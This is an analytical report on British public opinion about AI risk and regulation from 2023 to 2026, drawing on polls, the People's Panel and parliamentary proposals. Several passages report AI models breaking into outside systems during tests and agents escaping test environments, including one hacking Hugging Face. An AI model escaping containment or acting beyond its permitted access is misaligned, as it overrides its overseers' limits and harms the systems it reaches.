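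Before the summit, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the polling company Deltapoll to survey nine countries from 9 to 13 October, including 1,090 adults in the UK. The resulting report, *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, found that 76% of the British sample agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, the joint highest with Singapore, and 62% supported a government-backed safety institute to do such testing. Sunak could therefore claim public backing for the institute he launched at the summit, although the questions didn't mention cost.

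Campaigners found similar support for a stricter proposal. In a poll by the AI Safety Communications Centre, 83% favoured making companies prove their models safe before release. PauseAI, a campaign group, lists the result in *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* but gives no date or sample size for the poll.

One poll did include a trade-off. Survation, polling for Luminate, a foundation that funds work on technology and democracy, asked whether technology companies should put quality and safety first even if it takes longer, or innovate rapidly even if that involves risks. *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported on the second day of the summit that 71% chose safety and 12% chose speed. Hayward thought this put voters closer to Labour, which had just proposed that companies report to a regulator before training models above a certain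 capability. The poll is better evidence of caution than the agree/disagree questions, but "quality and safety" is an attractive phrase, and the question was about how companies should behave, not about Labour's policy.

### The People's Panel on AI

The summit had no seats for ordinary members of the public. In *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), an evidence review published around the same time, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that policymakers still often overlooked public voices. Connected by Data, an organisation that promotes public involvement in decisions about data and AI, responded to the summit by convening a People's Panel, with support from the institute and others.

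A deliberative panel of this kind brings together a small number of people, gives them time to question experts and argue with one another, and then asks what they would recommend. The results show what people may conclude once they know more, and why, but not how many others would agree. To estimate how common an opinion is, pollsters ask a large number of people what they think now, and most of them answer within seconds.

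Organisers usually choose panel members by lot. Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) explains that randomness gives a panel legitimacy because everyone has a chance to serve. The lottery for the People's Panel was much narrower. The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in such selections, wrote to people on an opt-in list, and more than 490 expressed an interest. It then drew 12 at random, balancing gender, age, ethnicity, place and experience of AI, according to Davies (2023) in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*. The 12 were aged 22 to 70 and all lived in England. Eleven completed the process.

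Balancing the panel could not make up for its small size or its reliance on volunteers. Even a random sample of 11 Britons would give percentages with a margin of error of about 30 points.

The members met online in late October and then spent four days in London. They attended sessions of the AI Fringe, a programme of public events that ran alongside the summit, watched the summit's livestream, questioned experts and tried out AI tools. On the last day they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists in full:

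1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces
4. training and support for workers, perhaps with a fund that employers pay into
5. a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on
6. a focus on using AI to meet human needs
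7. transparency at all times, for example through a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators could open after an accident

On regulation, the panel's discussions went further than the list. According to the organisers' chapter in a paper from the AI Fringe, members asked why Britain was not developing stronger binding rules, as the European Union was, and wanted penalties for companies that broke them.

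Three of the seven recommendations would give citizens a role in governing AI, which Connected by Data also campaigns for. The members may well have reached that view themselves after a week of being consulted. But the organisers designed the programme, and a panel run by an AI company or a trade union might have had other priorities.

The organisers, Tennison and Davies, also wrote in *Let’s give people power over AI* that members mostly felt fear at the start and became more hopeful as they learned the limits of the tools, such as ChatGPT's inability to answer questions about that day's weather. But the words members chose on the first evening included "curious", "intrigued" and "potential" as well as "frightened" and "nervous", so the starting mood was less gloomy than this suggests. It is also doubtful that the same lesson would reassure people now, because the tools have since lost many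 of those limits.

### The dispute over the agenda

Many critics thought the summit was about the wrong dangers. A week before it opened, the Institute for Government (2023) noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. Civil society groups that attended issued a joint statement calling for regulation of harms already well established. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* gives their examples, such as software that affects workers' pay and automated decisions about who receives benefits. Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, argued at the summit that the push for ever larger models would concentrate power in the few companies that control the computing power and data (Kak, in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

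Other campaigners thought the summit addressed the right subject but was not ambitious enough. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) used billboards in London to call for a pause in scaling up AI, and advertised a protest at Bletchley Park for the summit's opening day. These campaigners saw the danger from future models as a reason to act before those models existed.

The organisers did not accept that their agenda was narrow. One of them told a parliamentary committee that they had taken "a quite broad view" of safety, which covered both who has access to powerful systems and whether the systems do what users intend (UK Parliament transcript). Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted that the declaration opened with existing uses and harms of AI.

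Some polling supported critics of the agenda. When YouGov repeated its question about people's first thoughts on AI in the week of the summit, 18% chose the risk to humanity's survival and 50% chose everyday matters such as jobs. *AI-pocalypse No*, a paper from Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour leadership, argued that the government was avoiding what really concerned voters. In the think tank's own poll, misinformation was the most common concern, at 82%, followed by job losses and the monitoring of workers. Unemployment also ranked well ahead of an AI takeover in a 2023 poll by the research company Public First.

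| Poll | Job losses | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| PADAI, August 2023 | 45% | 34% chose humans losing control over AI |
| Public First, 2023 | 49% | 29% chose AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation |
| Labour Together, 2023 | 73% | "Existential risk" came fourth |

Jobs ranked higher every time, but fourth place is high for a danger that the think tank considered a distraction. The public also did not rank all present harms above future ones. In PADAI, more than twice as many people chose loss of control as chose bias, one of the critics' central concerns.

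When asked, people also supported strong measures against future dangers. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI on 18 and 19 October, 60% backed an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI and 78% backed a global watchdog. Respondents supported every regulation the poll proposed, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). The group took this as a sign of consensus, but it may partly reflect people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests.

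The polls therefore support the critics on which harms worry people most, but not on keeping catastrophic risk off the agenda. Worry is also a poor guide to what an international summit should discuss, because a government can retrain workers without China's help but can't control the world's most powerful models alone. Savanta came closest to asking about the agenda. It listed six areas of possible harm, taken from the government's AI white paper, and asked people which was most important to discuss with other countries at the summit. National security came top with 31%, which fits the government's case better than the critics', although the list didn't include jobs or loss of control.

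The People's Panel did not take sides either. Its members wanted to hear more about climate change and the harms of social media, but they also wanted practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

### Whether opinion changed afterwards

No survey shows that the summit had a lasting effect on public opinion. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) found that 25% of adults said they knew at least a fair amount about AI in September 2023, and Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024) put the figure at 26% the following March. In ONS surveys, the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits hardly changed between November 2023 and August 2024. Public First found in 2024 that 47% expected AI to reach human level by the end of the 2030s, compared with 49% a year earlier.

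These are weak tests, because a person could remember the summit well and still give the same answers. The first ONS figure also comes from the month of the summit, so any immediate effect might already be in it. Fieldwork for ONS (2023), the earlier ONS survey that mentions the summit, ended on 1 October.

The build-up to the summit also seems to have had little effect. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that answers to every question in its summit-week survey were much the same as in May, despite new warnings in the media. The share of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction had risen months earlier, around the time of the AI companies' joint statement.

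PADAI can't show whether the public noticed the summit. Interviews for the third wave ended in August 2023, before the summit, but the government published the results that December, with a blog post by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *The tide is changing* (2023), so they are easy to mistake for a reaction to it. By the next wave, in the summer of 2024, there had been a general election and most of a year of other news about AI.

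## Has concern grown since 2023, and does it matter to people politically?

Britons have become more worried about AI since 2023, with most of the measurable change coming between 2025 and the summer of 2026, but few treat it as a political priority. When Ipsos asked people in January 2026 to name the important issues facing the country, 2% mentioned AI or technology, compared with 41% who mentioned immigration.

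### What the repeated questions show

Few polling companies have repeated a question about AI's general effects often enough to show a trend. Ipsos has done so in two international surveys, the AI Monitor and Global Trends. *The British reserve* (Ipsos, 2026) gives the British results of the AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries. On 11 September, Ipsos (2026) released two British results from Global Trends. Public First surveyed UK adults about AI in 2023 and again in 2024.

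| Series | Question | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos Global Trends | Fear that "technological progress is destroying our lives" | 55% (2025) | 62% (2026) |
| Ipsos Global Trends | Agree that AI is having a positive impact on the world | 42% (2025) | 35% (2026) |
| Ipsos Global Trends | Disagree that it is | 41% (2025) | 49% (2026) |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Think products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% (2026) |
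| Ipsos AI Monitor | Are excited by products and services using AI | 37% (2025) | 29% (2026) |
| Public First | Expect AI to reach human level by the end of the 2030s | 49% (2023) | 47% (2024) |

Every Ipsos result became seven or eight points more pessimistic. Ignoring the effect of weighting, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points between rounds of 1,000 British respondents, or about six points between rounds of 500. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the shift, especially across so many results.

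A change in who answers Ipsos' surveys could have affected all of its results, but ONS surveys, which use random samples, show a shift in the same direction. The share of people who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% to 20% over 21 months, then to 27% in the ten months to June 2026.

Earlier changes were smaller and less consistent. Public First found that worry, anxiety and fear grew between 2023 and 2024, but curiosity was still the most common emotion. In the second survey, 39% expected AI to make society better and 31% expected it to make society worse. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*, a press release from a think tank that promotes innovation, accurately reported both the optimism and the growth in worry, but put the optimism in the headline and the worry further down. Answers to the ONS question on risks and benefits hardly changed over roughly the same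 period, and neither did comparable answers in PADAI, the government's tracker.

The ONS has also found little change since 2023 in the share of people who expect AI to benefit them personally. Views of AI's effect on the world have worsened more. A person may find a chatbot useful at work and still think the country would be better off without AI.

The Global Trends question about technology "destroying our lives" is the weakest evidence about AI, although it has the most dramatic result. Ipsos has asked it since 1997, and the 2026 figure is the highest yet. But the share who agree has doubled since 2013, so much of the increase came before ChatGPT existed. Respondents may also have been thinking of smartphones or social media. Ipsos asks people to agree with a strongly worded statement, which probably raises the figure in every year.

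Differences in wording also make it risky to compare levels between series. In June 2026 only 13% told ONS that AI had more benefits than risks, about a third of the share who gave the similar answer to Ipsos. One reason is that ONS offered "equal benefits and risks" as an answer, and 43% chose it. Ipsos asked about products and services, which may bring to mind a phone or a shopping website more readily than a cyberattack.

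### The September 2026 warnings

YouGov published the article *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* no later than 18 September 2026, presenting it as a look at public opinion after a series of warnings about AI that week.

YouGov asked the public its question about AI "ending all human life" on 10 September, after several alarming reports. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Other developers had similar incidents.

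These events cannot explain most of the documented growth in concern. ONS finished its interviews on 28 June, before any of them. Ipsos released its Global Trends figures on 11 September, so some of its respondents may have heard about the first incidents, but hardly any can have been reacting to the later warnings. Worry had already been increasing for at least a year when YouGov reported its rise.

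September's news may have added to it, but a poll taken in the same week as frightening headlines can't show whether the effect will last. YouGov's earlier results around major AI events were mixed. The share of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction was much higher in the days after the May 2023 statement on extinction risk than in early 2022, but answers to YouGov's broader questions barely changed during the Bletchley Park summit that November.

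By October, YouGov was emphasising more ordinary concerns. Its *Britons are concerned about AI* singled out privacy and trust. People may have been just as worried about catastrophe as in September, but the warnings had evidently not stopped them worrying about everyday problems.

### Why concern has grown

Some people who had no opinion in 2023 have since formed a negative one, but greater awareness explains only part of the rise in concern. On the ONS question about risks and benefits, the share answering "more risks than benefits" rose by 12 points between November 2023 and June 2026, while "don't know" fell by seven. Even if all seven points went to "more risks", the other five must have come from people who would once have thought the benefits at least equal to the risks.

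Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people pessimistic either. In PADAI, people who said they could explain AI were more hopeful about its effect on society than those who could not. YouGov concluded from its December 2025 poll that "exposure to AI has not built trust", which reasonably describes a country where many people use AI and most are uneasy about it. But to show how exposure affects people, YouGov would have to compare users with similar non-users, or interview the same people before and after they start using AI.

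The ONS results by age are a rough test of whether using AI changes people's minds about it. In June 2026, 66% of people aged 70 or over had not knowingly used AI in the previous year, compared with 20% of those aged 16 to 29. ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits. If using AI strongly reassured or alarmed people, the young and old would probably have given different answers. But the age groups also differ in many other ways, which could have offset any effect of using AI.

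Fear for jobs fits the timing better. The share of adults who told the ONS that employment was an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026. Over about the same period, the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 25% to 38%.

The two increases may have separate causes. The Work Foundation, a research institute at Lancaster University, argued in *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026) that AI appeared to be "compounding" fears about the job market. But the paper accepted that the evidence on whether AI was currently driving unemployment was inconclusive, and it also pointed to redundancies, a slowing labour market and stagnating real wages. Those conditions would make people worry about employment even without AI.

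Fear of losing one's own job can't be the whole explanation either. Only 4% of people aged 70 or over told the ONS that AI could put their job at risk, but this age group was just as likely as younger adults to see more risks than benefits. They may be worried about their grandchildren's jobs, or about fraud and fake news. Similarly, the Ipsos AI Monitor found that 56% of Britons expected AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years, while 22% expected it to replace them in their own job within five years.

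Even these general fears may not be new. In 2024, 66% told Public First that AI was likely to increase unemployment. In December 2025, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that 74% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but the wording and samples differed, so the eight-point gap does not show that concern rose.

Ipsos also suggests that excitement fell because AI has not lived up to the hype. Only 35% of Britons said that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the previous three to five years, compared with an average of 54% across the 32 countries. The models improved enormously over those years, so any disappointment must be about what people got out of them. Disappointment could explain why fewer people are excited, but it is a poor explanation for why more people think AI is harmful, because a product that changes little should not frighten people much.

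Concern about the environment may also play a part. In the same survey, 49% of Britons did not think that AI's potential benefits to society were worth the environmental costs. Ipsos gives no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether this objection has become more common.

News about AI probably also contributed to the longer trend, but no British survey has isolated its effect. International comparisons suggest that the technology and the news about it don't fully explain British opinion. AI products made 62% of Britons nervous in 2026, against an average of 50% across the 32 countries, although people elsewhere use many of the same models and hear about many of the same incidents. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the more anxious countries. Their shared language and media might contribute to this anxiety, but so might other things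 they have in common.

The available surveys cannot show how much each of these causes contributed to the increase, because ONS and Ipsos interview different people each time. Job fears are the best-supported explanation, mainly because of the timing.

### Worried people who use AI anyway

YouGov reported in October 2026 that about half of Britons use AI every week, and their concerns did not appear to be stopping them. In December 2025, 75% of people were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. If that figure still held in October, at least a quarter of the population both used AI weekly and had that concern, and the true share was probably higher.

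Many people respond to their doubts about AI by using it carefully. In the AI Monitor, 50% of Britons said they used AI tools they did not fully trust, and 74% did not trust AI's answers enough to use them without checking. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security. An earlier King's survey, *AI and the future of work* (2026), found that more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but also that more expected to use it than did not.

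People can use AI and still worry about it. In an Ipsos survey, 45% of British workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year. A worker who gave it up would lose that time without slowing down the companies building frontier AI. Growth in the number of users is therefore weak evidence that the public approves of where AI is heading.

The King's finding also makes the link between use and worry harder to interpret. If worried people cut back, the heaviest users will tend to be the least worried, even if using AI has reassured nobody. It would therefore be easy to misread a survey that found frequent users more optimistic as evidence that using AI reduces worry.

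### Where AI ranks among political issues

The Ipsos Issues Index is the clearest measure of AI's salience. Each month Ipsos telephones about 1,000 adults in Great Britain and asks them to name the most important issue facing the country, then any other important issues. The answers are unprompted, so people mention AI only if they think of it themselves (Ipsos, *Immigration remains Britain’s biggest issue*, 2026).

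Only 2% of people mentioned "AI / Technology" as an important issue in Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026). That is about 20 of the 1,004 people interviewed, and some of them may have meant technology other than AI. Less than half of one per cent called it the most important issue. It ranked level with council tax and mental health, and well below housing (14%) and crime (8%).

Three later editions of the index show which other issues concerned the public. The September figures come from Ipsos' *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), the main October figures from Ipsos' *Issues Index*, and the November figures from Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026). The table shows the percentage who mentioned each issue, with a dash where Ipsos' summaries give no figure.

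| Issue, 2026 | January | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 41 | 44 | 40 | 37 |
| Economy | 34 | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Inflation | 23 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Defence and foreign affairs | 24 | 16 | – | 18 |
| NHS | 24 | – | 22 | 17 |
| AI or technology | 2 | – | – | 17 at most |

The last figure is an upper limit, because AI was not in the top five in November and the NHS, in fifth place, had 17%. AI's figure may well have been far lower.

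ONS asks about important issues differently, letting people select as many as they like from a list. Between 7 October and 1 November 2026, ONS (2026) surveyed 3,520 people, of whom 90% selected the cost of living, 79% the NHS and 71% the economy. The bulletin gives figures for several less common concerns, down to industrial action at 10%, but none for AI. Someone who expects AI to take their job could have selected employment, which 51% selected.

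The two surveys show how much higher an issue can score when people choose from a list. In October, 79% of people selected the NHS from the ONS list, but only 22% mentioned it unprompted in the Ipsos interviews. AI would score more than 2% if it were on a list and people could tick everything that mattered to them, but that would be little evidence that it could decide anyone's vote.

YouGov's method falls between the two. Its long-running tracker, *The most important issues facing the country 2011-2026*, shows people a list of issues but lets them tick no more than three. AI therefore registers only when people choose it over issues such as immigration or health.

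On 14 October 2026, YouGov also asked people to choose the "biggest threat to the UK" from a list (*From the following list, which do you consider to be the biggest*, 2026). This question is useful for comparing AI with other dangers, but it cannot replace the issues question, because someone might consider AI or a hostile country the greatest threat to Britain and still choose a party for its policy on rents.

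### How wide concern and low priority fit together

Rating concern about AI is different from ranking AI against other issues. A person can be concerned about 20 things at once but will mention only a few in an interview. Much of the concern is also mild. In YouGov's December 2025 poll, most of those who worried about AI as a threat to humanity were only "somewhat" concerned.

Most of the issues people mention first already affect them, and something that might happen in ten years will rarely come to mind before those. People pay higher prices every week and may have been waiting months for an operation, whereas only about a third feel AI has profoundly changed their lives.

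AI also affects the issues that people name instead of it. Diffusion's report, which draws on the same December 2025 survey as *UK Compass*, argues that voters encounter AI through the things they already care about, such as jobs, housing, the NHS and the cost of living. They come across it in hiring tools, credit scores, pricing software and systems that sort medical appointments, often without calling it AI.

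The argument is persuasive for jobs and for crime, since 63% of people told the ONS that AI could make them more likely to fall victim to cybercrime. It is less persuasive about politics. Someone who doesn't know that software rejected their job application has a grievance about work rather than an opinion about AI regulation. The report also advises on which political messages about AI are strongest, which creates an incentive to find AI relevant to every issue it examines.

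People can have preferences about AI policy even if the issue is not a priority for them. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, published in the spring of 2026, 47% supported a tax on work done by AI, 20% opposed it, and the remaining third took neither side. But a government would risk little by ignoring the 47% if hardly any of them based their vote on the issue, which helps to explain how Labour could leave its manifesto promise on AI unfulfilled without much public protest.

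### Whether autumn 2026 changed this

AI had not become one of the country's leading issues by mid-November, but its salience may have grown quickly from a very low base. The largest increase for any issue in the September index was six points, for inflation, so AI cannot have gained more than that between August and September. If it was still at 2% in August, it could have quadrupled to 8% in a month and remained far behind immigration. Burnham's remark that its salience had grown at an "unbelievable" rate since July could be true even if AI was not a priority for most voters.

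Ipsos may also have conducted its September interviews before some of that month's warnings, since it often interviews people in the first half of the month, as it did in January, April and July. By the November index, the public had had two months to hear about them.

Unprompted answers can change fast when something dramatic happens. Concern about defence and foreign affairs doubled in March 2026 after conflict with Iran broke out, but had fallen to 11% by August. If AI's salience jumped in September, it may fade in the same way unless further incidents keep AI in the news or more people begin to feel its effects at work.

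Ipsos published the November index on the 20th, ten days before Burnham's warning to MPs. At the same hearing, Burnham discussed the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which was more concrete than most of the warnings in September. The December index will be the first that can show whether people noticed.

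## Do Britons want a law on frontier AI and stronger powers for the AI Security Institute?

Large majorities of Britons say yes in polls. In January 2025, 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Security Institute (AISI), and 60% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. But the main polls predate the bills and committee reports of 2026, and few of their questions mentioned the possible downsides of stricter rules. These polls are better evidence of the general direction of opinion than of support for any particular measure now before Parliament.

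### What the institute can do now

AISI tests the models that companies choose to give it. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) points out that AISI can neither make a company change a model nor rule that one is too dangerous to release.

The AI Security Institute cannot require developers to give it access to their models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. Publicity was the main sanction available, because refusing broke no law.

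Parliament could give the institute the power to see models, demand changes to them or stop their release. A person might support the first and oppose the last, so a poll on "stronger powers" is useful only if pollsters specify which ones.

### The proposals of 2026

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made the most drastic proposal. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to support it. They also wanted an international agreement. Stan reports that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

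The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and published the letter, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI also commissioned the main British polls on a ban. The law firm notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that on 14 September the committee called for an oversight body with strong powers and a new AI law covering the whole supply chain. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them, so its proposals go well beyond frontier AI.

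The government chose a narrower route. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, it said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, including systems that evade human oversight.

Within days the government had tabled a new clause. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions. The bill might cover a developer because an energy company or data centre used its model, even if the model was not unusually capable. Smith also objects that the government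 introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it.

The fullest set of proposals came on 18 November from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which identified ten gaps in the British system. Several concern frontier developers directly:

- no legal right of access to models
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
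- too little control over how companies train models and use them internally before release
- no power to restrict or halt deployment

The committee recommended ways to fill each gap, and suggested that Britain might also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made AISI's work possible. That could be hard if AISI became the regulator, because companies may be less candid with scientists who can punish them.

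Pressure has also come from MPs who oversee technology policy. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three months later, PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported a call for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption.

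### Why the government has held back a frontier AI bill

Narayan, the minister for AI, has argued that a ban on superintelligence is unnecessary. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told the Labour conference Britain had effectively banned it already. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

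This argument is weak, because a shortage of data centres is not a prohibition and may not last. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the legal position. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owner, and a developer with the right licences can train a model lawfully. Neither obstacle would protect Britons from a system built abroad.

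The government's stronger argument for caution is that most frontier developers are based in other countries. Burnham wants common international principles before further British legislation, which would be harder to enforce if Britain acted alone. But he has not ruled out a law. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

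### The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll

The Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults was only about regulation. Parker reports these results:

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Independent regulation of AI | 89% said it was important |
| Power for government or regulators to halt the use and distribution of tools found to cause harm | 89% in favour |
| Power to remove harmful tools from public access | 85% in favour |
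| Mandatory safety testing | 82% in favour |
| No roll-out of AI products until they are "proved to be safe" | 89% agreed |

Three questions each produced a figure of 89%, and press reports have combined two of them. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* and TechRound both reported that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. According to Parker, one question asked people to rate the importance of independent regulation, and another covered powers. Someone could think independent regulation is important and still be content with Britain's existing regulators, several of which are already independent of ministers.

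People can also rate one option as important without giving up another. In NatCen's 2024 random-sample survey, people had to choose who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, and 58% chose an independent regulator. The two results are compatible, but the lower one is better evidence of what people prefer when there are alternatives.

The public does not seem to want companies to regulate themselves. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, summarised the findings as showing that people prefer an independent regulator to self-regulation, and TechRound reported little comfort with companies setting standards alone. Neither gives a percentage. People may still expect companies to do much of the work, since as many chose developers as chose a regulator in 2024.

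The questions Parker quotes refer to AI products, services and tools, not to frontier models. A respondent who wanted a regulator to halt a harmful tool could have been thinking of a medical app that gives dangerous advice. The regulator in that question would also be acting after a tool had been "found to cause harm", which would be too late if a model's first serious failure was a catastrophe.

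### YouGov's polls for ControlAI

ControlAI's polls deal more directly with the most capable systems. In the first, YouGov found 60% support in October 2023 for an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. For a longer poll, YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. The table combines the figures in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) with Perrigo's descriptions of some of the measures.

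| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A law requiring developers to prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| Legal accountability for companies whose AI causes harm | 82% |
| Monitoring of large clusters of computers | 76% |
| A ban on AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Making AISI a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the "quick development" of superintelligence | 73% |
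| Licences for AI development | 71% |
| A ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

ControlAI's summary paraphrases the questions, which makes some results hard to interpret. "Halting the quick development" of superintelligence could mean stopping work on it or only slowing it down, so the 73% is not clear evidence of support for a pause.

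The ranking of the measures is more informative than any single percentage. Testing and proof of safety were more popular than licences, and bans on self-improving or smarter-than-human AI were the least popular. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 27% supported a law requiring proof of safety but did not support a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

In practice, a ban and a requirement to prove safety might have similar effects. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems until they can be proved safe. AISI said in November 2026 that there was no such proof yet for substantially more capable systems. If that remained true, a strict requirement for proof would keep many of the same models off the market as a ban. People probably prefer the requirement because, unlike a ban, it sounds like a test that a responsible company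 could pass.

Nobody has settled what proof would involve, either. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, the first of which was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The 87% agree on a principle but might disagree widely about how safe a model has to be.

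Events have also changed what some of the questions mean. In January 2025, a ban on AI that can escape its environment may have seemed a precaution against future systems. AI agents have since broken out of test environments, so the same ban might apply to models that people already use. Support could be higher now because the danger is better known, or lower because people could lose models they use.

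BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* objected that a British ban would be futile because other countries would build the technology anyway. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham partly met this objection by also asking for an international agreement. But the objection does not seem to affect public support much. The treaty in the 2023 poll would bind other countries and the ban in the 2025 poll would not, yet both had 60% support. Respondents may have been reacting mainly to the idea of smarter-than-human AI rather than judging whether the measure would work.

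Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, which uses a YouGov survey from December 2025, reaches a different conclusion about bans. It concludes that Britons want AI that serves people like them and are not asking anyone to stop building it. That is a communications strategist's interpretation, and Diffusion worked with the Minderoo Foundation, so it is no more neutral than ControlAI's. Both conclusions could be true, since a person could support a ban on superintelligence and be happy for companies to keep improving ordinary AI tools.

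### Which polls match which proposals

The table pairs each of the main proposals with the closest question.

| Proposal in 2026 | Closest question | Result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's ban on superintelligence | Ban on smarter-than-human AI (ControlAI, 2025) | 60% | Superintelligence is a higher threshold |
| New clause in the cyber bill | Mandatory testing by AISI (ControlAI, 2025) | 82% | The clause depends on links to essential services |
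| Human rights committee's oversight body | Importance of independent regulation (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) | 89% | People did not have to choose a new body |
| Legal right of access to models | Mandatory testing by AISI (ControlAI, 2025) | 82% | Testing requires access, but the question was about testing |
| Safety evidence before release | Proof of safety before release (ControlAI, 2025) | 87% | "Proof" is stricter than "evidence" |
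| Power to halt deployment | Power to halt tools found to cause harm (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) | 89% | The committee's power is not limited to proven harm |

The 2024 survey may be a better match for the power to halt deployment, since 88% thought a power to stop products was important. National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* describes this power as covering any product "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm", including those that had not yet caused any. But the question was again about products of any kind.

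No published British poll appears to include a question about the cyber bill's actual clause or one that names Sobel's bill. Pollsters also do not seem to have tested support for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies or for mandatory incident reporting, although both would probably be popular.

The more important omission is the question of who should hold the powers. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, so it is not an independent regulator. The 89% who value independence therefore don't necessarily support strengthening AISI, and some might object to ministers controlling the body that decides which models Britons can use. ControlAI found 74% support for making AISI a regulator, but nothing in its account suggests that respondents could choose a separate body instead. A pollster could settle this with one question offering both options.

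### What happens when a question names a cost

People support safety rules even when a question mentions delay. The 89% who wanted AI products proved safe before roll-out did so "even if this slows things down". That is no lower than the 87% in ControlAI's poll, whose published summary doesn't mention delay. When Survation made people choose between safety and speed in 2023, a large majority also chose safety.

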